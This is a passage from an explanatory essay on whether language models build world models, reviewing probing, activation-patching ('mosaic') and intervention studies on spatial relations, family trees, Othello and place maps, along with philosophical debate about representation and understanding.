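Spatial descriptions are closer to Johnson-Laird's own examples. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model short descriptions of where objects were, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. They used 61 objects and six relations, and linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly.

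They then reduced the directions for these relations to the three dimensions in which they varied most. In those three dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, as did the other opposites. Adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gave a direction within about 7 degrees of the one for "diagonally above and to the right", but the difference was 67 degrees in the full activations. Keeping only three dimensions removes much of what doesn't fit this pattern, so the pattern describes only part of what the model computes.

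Pushing the activations along one of these directions often changed the model's answer about where an object was. The answer matched the intended relation in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". These edits are hard to interpret, because adding the vector for "above" just before the answer may only make the word "above" more probable, without changing any representation of the scene. The probes have a similar problem, because the prompt stated every relation they identified. A mental model should also contain relations the text leaves out, such as where the book is in relation to the table.

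### Eleven models and fourteen kinds of relation

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested directly whether models infer relations that a text does not state. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. They tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two relations among three people or things, then asked a question. The models had to answer in one word, without worked examples or written reasoning.

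The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings (such as who is taller or which building is further east), interactions (such as genes that activate or repress one another) and equivalences (such as whether two variables are equal). Larger models performed much better. In most settings, models with more than about 10 billion parameters reliably inferred relations that the text didn't state. They still did so when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names, so they weren't relying on what they had learned about particular names.

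### How the mosaic method works

A question that comes after the description can draw on it only through the activations the model computed while processing it. Qin and colleagues therefore combined activations from different texts and used the model's own answers to find out what the combination represented. They call this a mosaic. In their main example, one text is "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The other is "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The experiment has three steps:

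1. Run the model on both texts and record the activations for every token at every layer.
2. In the recording of Alice's family, replace all the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve".
3. Hold this mosaic fixed while the model processes a question, and record its answer.

The answer to "Who is Eve's mother?" distinguishes between two ways the model might represent the family. If it stores each relation as a fact attached to a name, Eve's activations would carry "has mother Daisy" with them, and the answer would be Daisy. If it represents the family's structure without names and attaches each name to a role, Eve would take Beth's role, and the answer would be Alice.

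Gemma 3 27B answered "Alice". It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence in the mosaic still read "Beth has daughter Carol". Alice was still Carol's grandmother. The model had evidently linked both mentions of Beth to one role, which Eve now shared. When the researchers asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve.

A record of word order alone can't explain this. In the mosaic's word order, "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", Eve has a mother but no daughter. Swapping the position signals attached to the names also made little difference. Qin and colleagues found similar results in every setting and model they tested, provided the model could do the task.

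### Names plus roles

The simplest way to attach a name to a role would be to add two vectors. The activations for name $n$ in role $s$ would then be

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

To test this, the researchers put the same name in two roles. Daisy was the grandmother in one text and the granddaughter in another. Subtracting her activations as grandmother from her activations as granddaughter cancels her name and leaves only the difference between the roles:

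$$\delta = \phi_{\text{role}}(\text{granddaughter}) - \phi_{\text{role}}(\text{grandmother})$$

They then added $\delta$ to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. If name and role vectors add, this should make Alice the granddaughter and Carol the grandmother, and the model did answer as if the two had swapped roles. The same $\delta$ worked for different names, which is the main evidence that the role vector doesn't depend on who fills the role. Some ordering settings were exceptions, perhaps because copies of the original roles remained at later tokens.

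The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine binds places to sights by multiplying their codes. Addition can be enough here because each name has its own token. If the model added all three names and all three roles into a single vector, that vector would not indicate which name went with which role.

### Stored links or a shared coordinate system

The model could represent the family's structure in two ways. It could store each stated relation as a link between two roles and follow the links when a question requires it. Or it could give each person a location in a shared coordinate system as the text introduces them, much as an animal updates its position by path integration. It could then work out the relation between any two people from their locations, without following the links.

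A simple coordinate for a family is the number of generations above or below Alice.

| Text | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | −1 | −2 | granddaughter |
| Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | 1 | 0 | sister |

Both texts contain the words "has daughter Carol". Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for these words in the granddaughter text with those from the sister text. If the model stores links, this should change nothing, because these activations hold only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both texts. If it uses coordinates, the new activations should contain Carol's location from the sister text, and the model should treat her as Alice's sister. The models generally still treated her as the granddaughter, and the results in the other settings also mostly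 favoured links.

The clearest exceptions came from family trees. The researchers reversed the experiment by putting Carol's activations from the granddaughter text into the sister text. Gemma 3 27B then answered some questions as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, as coordinates predict, but its answer to another question about the same mosaic followed the links. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, although both texts state it in the same words. Coordinates can explain this too, because they would place Beth one generation above Alice and Carol two below, so Beth could no longer be Carol's mother.

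Llama 3.1 70B deviated in one case even in the original version of the experiment. Its activations at the second relation word ("daughter") depended on both relations in the text, while those at Carol's name depended mainly on the latest one. The models may therefore hold both kinds of information. It is unknown why they use one kind for some questions and the other kind for others.

### False memories that work in one direction

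To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that works this way has to find the role attached to Beth's name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to that role. Qin and colleagues proposed that separate key-value pairs in the attention steps handle the look-ups from name to role and from role to name. For the first, the key must carry information about the name and the value information about the role. For the second, the key must carry information about the role and the value information about the name.

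The name look-up has to come first, so names should matter in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones. The researchers removed name information from all other keys and values by replacing them with averages over many different names. The model could still answer, but it failed when they instead kept names only in early values and late keys. In Gemma 3 27B, they could remove names from all but about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total. These were enough for the task but not strictly necessary, since at some stages of the removal the discarded keys and values could also support the answers.

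They then replaced the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model now named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter, so no single family tree fit both answers.

The false memory worked in only one direction because the questions asked for a name. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers instead edited the keys that lead from Alice's name to her role. The model then answered yes to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" It can answer such questions by comparing the roles of the two names, without retrieving a name. Some edits in the ordering settings had unexpected effects, possibly because unedited pairs still held the original information.

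### How this compares with Johnson-Laird's theory

Qin and colleagues cite Craik on mental models, and their results bear on several of Johnson-Laird's claims, although they did not set out to test his theory.

The representation mirrors the parts of the situation more closely than the relations between them. The language model has one role for each person, however many times the text mentions them, and uses the same structure for any names, so the representation is more than a record of the sentences. In a mental model of three people standing in order of height, the arrangement itself represents the tallest person as taller than the shortest. A set of links doesn't connect those two people directly, and "taller than" is a label on each link, as it would be in a stored sentence.

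The links suggest that language models mostly derive the consequences of a text once there is a question, rather than reading them off a mental model. Combining two links to get a third relation resembles the rules of inference in Rips's rival theory. Qin and colleagues compare the process to a classical symbol-processing machine, though they stress that the description is approximate. The experiments with boxes also favour derivation at the time of the question. The best evidence against this view comes from BART and T5, whose activations already reflected that a beaker was empty before they generated the next instruction. Their encoders can revise the activations for earlier words, which the other models can't do.

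Family trees are not an ideal test of this point, because even someone with a complete family tree has to trace two lines to find a grandmother. Orderings are fairer, because three heights fit on a single line, but they cause a problem for the experiment on links and coordinates. Suppose Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol. Reversing the first relation leaves the order of Alice and Carol open, so coordinates would give no definite answer. One setting avoids this by giving exact age differences. If Alice is one year older than Beth, and Beth is one year older than Carol, then Carol is two years younger than Alice. If the first relation is reversed, Alice and Carol are the same age. The results were broadly similar across settings, which makes it less likely that the preference for links is specific to families.

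A mental model represents one consistent situation, so it can't have Alice as Beth's mother when the question is about Alice and someone else as Beth's mother when the question is about Beth. The edited language model gave inconsistent answers like this, much as people in the wormhole maze pointed in directions that no flat map could fit. But the edit changed only the name that the model retrieved for a role, so the underlying structure could still have been consistent.

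Johnson-Laird's theory makes its most distinctive predictions about text that fits several arrangements, but this is also where the evidence on language models is thinnest. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, either Alice or Carol could be the tallest, so the correct answer to "Is Alice taller than Carol?" is "Unknown". Qin and colleagues found that the models didn't reliably give this answer. A person who had built one arrangement and overlooked the other would make the same mistake, but so would a model biased towards "yes" over "unknown". Also asking "Is Carol taller than Alice?" would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that had built only one arrangement should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, while a model biased towards "yes" would answer "yes" to both.

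## What does a successful probe establish?

Much of the evidence that networks represent boards, maps and family trees begins with a probe that can decode them from the activations. Researchers may make any of four claims based on a good probe score, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the porch example |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the variable | The probe is accurate on new data | It tells lit from dark after new logs |
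| The network encodes more than the input gives away | The probe beats the best score from simple features of the input | It does better than a guess from the latest entry |
| The network uses the variable | Editing the variable changes the output as the new value predicts | Changing "lit" to "dark" makes "moth" improbable |
| The network has a structured model that supports new inferences | The network gets right answers that depend on relations it never learned directly | It works out what would happen if someone flipped both switches |

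Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. Lepori and colleagues, for example, could decode maps that language models mostly failed to use.

### Control tasks

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so some of its success may come from learning the task itself rather than from information in the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Researchers then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label.

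The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. In an invented example, a large probe scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 95 and 70. The linear probe gives better evidence about the network despite its lower score on the real labels, because it is less able to learn arbitrary labels by itself.

A control task doesn't show whether the input already reveals the answer. Suppose a probe locates places in New York by detecting the word "Brooklyn" in their names. A probe trained on random coordinates for the same places would fail on new names, so the original probe would look highly selective even though it was relying on the borough in the name.

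### Garg's floor and ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this problem by comparing a probe's score with two others. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The normalised score is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

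$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Garg first tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. A probe for the total weight had an R-squared of 0.64 on data like the training data, but only 0.40 on data with much more random error in each study. It looks as if the network's representation got worse. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier results revealed less about how the studies differed. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised scores are therefore

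$$\frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} \approx 0.78 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} \approx 0.82$$

The network's activations held about the same share of the available information in both cases.

Probes with different raw scores can also perform similarly relative to their floors. In scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, probes for how precisely each gene was measured in the input data scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered 57 and 52 per cent of the gap.

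### The scores for Othello and for places

Garg then computed floors for well-known probes. In the table, the Othello scores are accuracies and the scores for places are R-squared. Pairs of figures are for the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, in that order.

| Probe | Floor | Probe's score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
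| Othello: black, white or empty (nonlinear) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello: mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

The floor for Othello uses a record of who played on each square and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It identifies the empty squares, which are 46 per cent of the total, and gives the right colour for 64 per cent of the rest, so it scores about 0.8 overall. The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the linear black-or-white probe,

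$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

This probe therefore gives no evidence that the network works out which discs have flipped. It falls short of the floor partly because the floor used a nonlinear predictor, but a linear predictor with the same record still scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.76. The linear mine-or-theirs probe does show that the network accounts for flips, since it recovers 92 per cent of what the record of moves leaves out.

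These results depend on the choice of floor and the amount of training data. A predictor that knows only the square and the move number scores 0.62, and the linear black-or-white probe recovers a third of the gap above that. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares, which would give it a normalised score of about 0.9 with the same floor.

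For places, the floor is the score obtained from groups of two to four characters in the name. New York place names often contain boroughs and numbers. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. These scores therefore don't show whether either model has a map of the city. The larger model may have scored higher only because it made better use of clues in the names.

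The worldwide scores are well above what spelling provides, but a stricter floor would reduce the difference. Barenholtz's static vectors for Wikipedia articles scored 0.79 on places, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 to 0.90 on the same names. With the static vectors as the floor, the model would recover about half of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, instead of 70 per cent. Spelling is the right floor to measure what the model adds to a name, and static vectors are better to measure what it adds to word associations. Garg also had to set the ceiling for places at 1, because nobody knows the best possible score. That ceiling lowers the normalised scores, while a floor that is too low raises them, so they are approximate.

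Baselines matter for other claims about language models too. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so high accuracy on them can't establish whether the model represents its users.

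Testing a probe on a different kind of text can remove such clues. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. For comparisons of numbers, the wording alone is enough to tell which are true at least 97 per cent of the time. But the same probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 0.49, no better than chance. The probes had therefore found something other than wording that the two kinds of statement share.

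### How interventions can mislead

Garg's score doesn't test whether a network uses what a probe finds. Testing that requires an intervention, and the most convincing interventions have very specific predicted effects. When Li and colleagues edited one square in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the new board determined exactly which moves should be legal, and the network's predictions matched those moves. Damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves. By contrast, damage alone could explain why GPT-Neo stopped naming the right countries after Chen, Gan and colleagues edited its representations of cities.

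An edit can also have a specific effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a network has two activations, $u$ and $v$, on the porch logs. Activation $u$ is 1 when the lamp is lit and −1 when it is dark, but the later layers don't use it. Activation $v$ is always 0 on real logs, but if it were negative, the later layers would make "moth" less probable. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads the lamp's state perfectly, and it would do so with any weight on $v$, because $v$ is always 0 in the data.

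A researcher now changes "lit" to "dark" by subtracting the probe's weights:

$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The probability of "moth" falls, but only because the edit changed $v$, which plays no part in the network's ordinary predictions. The fall therefore doesn't show that the network ordinarily uses the lamp's state. If the researcher had instead copied both numbers from a real log with a dark lamp, (−1, 0), the prediction wouldn't have changed. Copying activations from real inputs helps to avoid this error, although numbers copied from different inputs may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

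Very strong edits can have the same problem. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that when researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. They take this as evidence that the feature is causally effective. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cautions that amplification, especially beyond the normal range, doesn't by itself show that the feature supports every inference about the bridge. The feature's response to ordinary text and pictures is better evidence of how the model recognises the bridge.

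Edits that have no effect are also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or recover it from the original input, as the agent in Arghal and colleagues' grids could. Researchers can learn more by comparing each edit with a random edit of the same size, and by testing a consequence of the edited fact as well as the fact itself.

### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. If a classifier can predict from a scan of a brain region whether someone is looking at a face or a house, researchers may conclude that the region represents this difference. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein called this inference the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain* (2019) and argued that it is mistaken. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of recordings, including one that has no effect on the rest of the brain. It also combines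 signals from the whole region, which perhaps no single neuron can do.

Researchers can strengthen the inference by checking whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. For example, if the classifier is less reliable for a particular picture, the person should be slower to categorise it. But a blurred picture could slow the person down and make the classifier less reliable for separate reasons. To show that the brain uses the information, researchers have to disturb the activity itself, as in the experiments that disrupted grid cells and made animals worse at path integration. This test is much easier in an artificial network, where researchers can record every activation and edit any of them.

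Brains also make it harder to set a ceiling. Garg used recordings from a brain region that responds to arm movement, made while a device bumped the hand, and tested how well a probe could predict the force that followed. With a floor based on the hand's position, movement and force before the bump, the probe recovered about 72 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling in one direction and 53 per cent in the other. But the ceiling was an estimate from what the experimenters had measured, and the neurons may have received other information from the muscles and joints. An artificial network computes its activations from a known input, so no probe can do better than the best possible prediction from that input.

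### What makes a representation structural

A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room gets warmer and switches the heating off. It carries information that the heating system uses, but it has no parts whose relations match relations in the room. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) distinguish simple detectors like this from structural representations. In a structural representation, the relations between the parts match relations in the target, and the system using it succeeds because of this match. For example, if a map swaps two towns, a traveller who uses it to reach one will arrive at the other.

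The second condition is necessary because, with enough activations to choose from, researchers can find a set whose relations mirror almost anything. Millière and Buckner therefore include both conditions in their minimal definition of a world model, which builds on work by İlker Yildirim and L. A. Paul. They think Othello-GPT meets this definition, because the probes show that some of its activations match the board and the edits show that its predictions of legal moves depend on those activations.

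This is convincing for the contents of the squares but less so for their arrangement. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probe directions for the 64 squares in two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares were close together, with rows and columns forming rough lines. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network relies on this arrangement. They also note that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it in probes trained on random transformations of the moves, so part of it may come from the probing method. A conventional program can store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and use separate rules to find which squares are in line. If Othello-GPT did something similar, edits to individual squares would still have worked. A direct test would distort the arrangement without changing the contents of the squares, then check whether the network chose illegal moves.

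A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a neuron in a frog's brain fires in response to flies and occasionally to bees. We could say that it represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Millière and Buckner answer that a state represents whatever evolution or training selected it to track. On this view, Othello-GPT's states represent the board, since the board determines which moves are legal.

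It is less clear what a successful probe establishes for language models, because training to predict the next word seems to reward tracking words rather than the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences changes this by rewarding factual accuracy. Oddly, this implies that a map of the world in a model trained only to predict text might not represent places at all, but the same activations, used in the same way, could represent them after further training.

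Millière and Buckner also discuss two stricter requirements. A world model might have to be coherent across the whole domain, and the system might have to use it to simulate possible futures. They see no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates sequences of moves before it outputs its next move.

### From a usable board to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz make the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has a form of understanding. They define understanding as grasping how things are connected. They consider a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A trained classifier could recover the jet streams from the simulated weather, but nobody would say the climate model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, that the codes for the squares are arranged like the board, and that editing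 these codes changes the network's moves.

The sceptic can accept much of this. Linearity and causal effects are good evidence of a usable representation, but a climate model could have one too. The strength of a jet stream is roughly an average of the winds in one part of the atmosphere, so a linear probe could probably read it from the model, and changing those winds would change the forecast. Beckmann and Queloz's better argument comes from the network trained on championship games. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, which fits their definition because the network was combining many facts about the position. They warn against extending the conclusion to the wider world, which is open-ended and noisy, unlike a board with 64 squares and no hidden information.

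Mitchell thinks the evidence for abstract world models is still weak. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' results and failed. She still worries that a huge collection of local rules can look like a general model until the situation is new enough. She suspects that people form more abstract models because they can't learn so many separate rules.

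The best reply is that local rules don't have to be brittle, as the coherence tests on the random-game Othello network showed. Mitchell's example of a 10-by-10 board would also test how easily the network learns a new game, as well as how it represents the old one, because the network has no tokens for the additional squares and would need further training. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a middle position, "fractured understanding", in which a network can capture real regularities and predict reliably even though its knowledge consists of pieces that work only locally.

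In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus demands more reliability. He defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable representations of a set of entities, like the board inside a conventional chess program. He reports that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from the opposing queen. Marcus concludes that these models never formed a proper model of the board. He regards Othello as the only solid case of researchers finding a world model inside a generative system.

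Karvonen had already found a usable board in a small network trained on chess, so Othello isn't the only case. Illegal moves don't show that a model has no board. It could have a wrong board, or a correct one that it failed to use, and a probe at the moment of the error could help show which. Marcus can answer that an unreliable board lacks the stability his definition requires. The disagreement is then partly about definitions, but his point about reliability matters to anyone who depends on the output. His examples are from 2025 or earlier and don't show how often later models make such errors.

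### Having a map and making one

Wu reports that Yildirim and Paul distinguish knowledge tied to a task from knowledge that rests on a structured model of the world. A model could predict text well using only the first kind, so good performance isn't enough to show that it has the second. One reply is that some tasks require both. Training a network to predict legal Othello moves strongly favors tracking the board, so the network may acquire a model of the game by learning the task.

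Gupta and Pruthi (2025), whose case studies Wu also discusses, argue that tracking states and how they change may not be enough for understanding. In Othello, a network could follow every disc without representing why corners are valuable (a disc there cannot be trapped between opposing discs). Defenders of world models can reply that they never claimed this much, since a representation of the board can be real and useful without explaining good strategy. Networks can also learn general principles. Wu describes another experiment, in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition where the total starts again from zero at 113. The network saw only 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers but learned a general procedure that also worked on the rest.

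Wu argues that having a good map and reasoning well with it doesn't show that a network can make one. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about the map. Both then receive a report on each of the 15 possible connections between six places in a different environment. One builds a new map, while the other can't and keeps the old one. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference.

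Wu also distinguishes learning from a complete description from learning from examples. A system might apply any rule it is told but be unable to find the rule behind a set of cases. Remembering what it has learned is a separate ability. On this account, the Othello experiments show that the trained network can apply a representation of the board, but not that it could work out another game from examples or remember that game later. Andrew Ng claimed in 2023 that the Othello work supports the view that language models build world models. Wu thinks the evidence justifies this claim for using the board, but not for learning new games.

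One objection is that Othello-GPT did make its map, using only moves. Wu answers that the training process made it, and that process is no longer part of the trained network. Baumgartner and colleagues' foraging network is a better counterexample. Its weights were fixed after training, yet it worked out the layout of each new grid from a random walk. It therefore made maps from observations, but only of small grids, and each map lasted only until the sequence ended. The experimenters chose the walks, so the network didn't have to decide where to explore.
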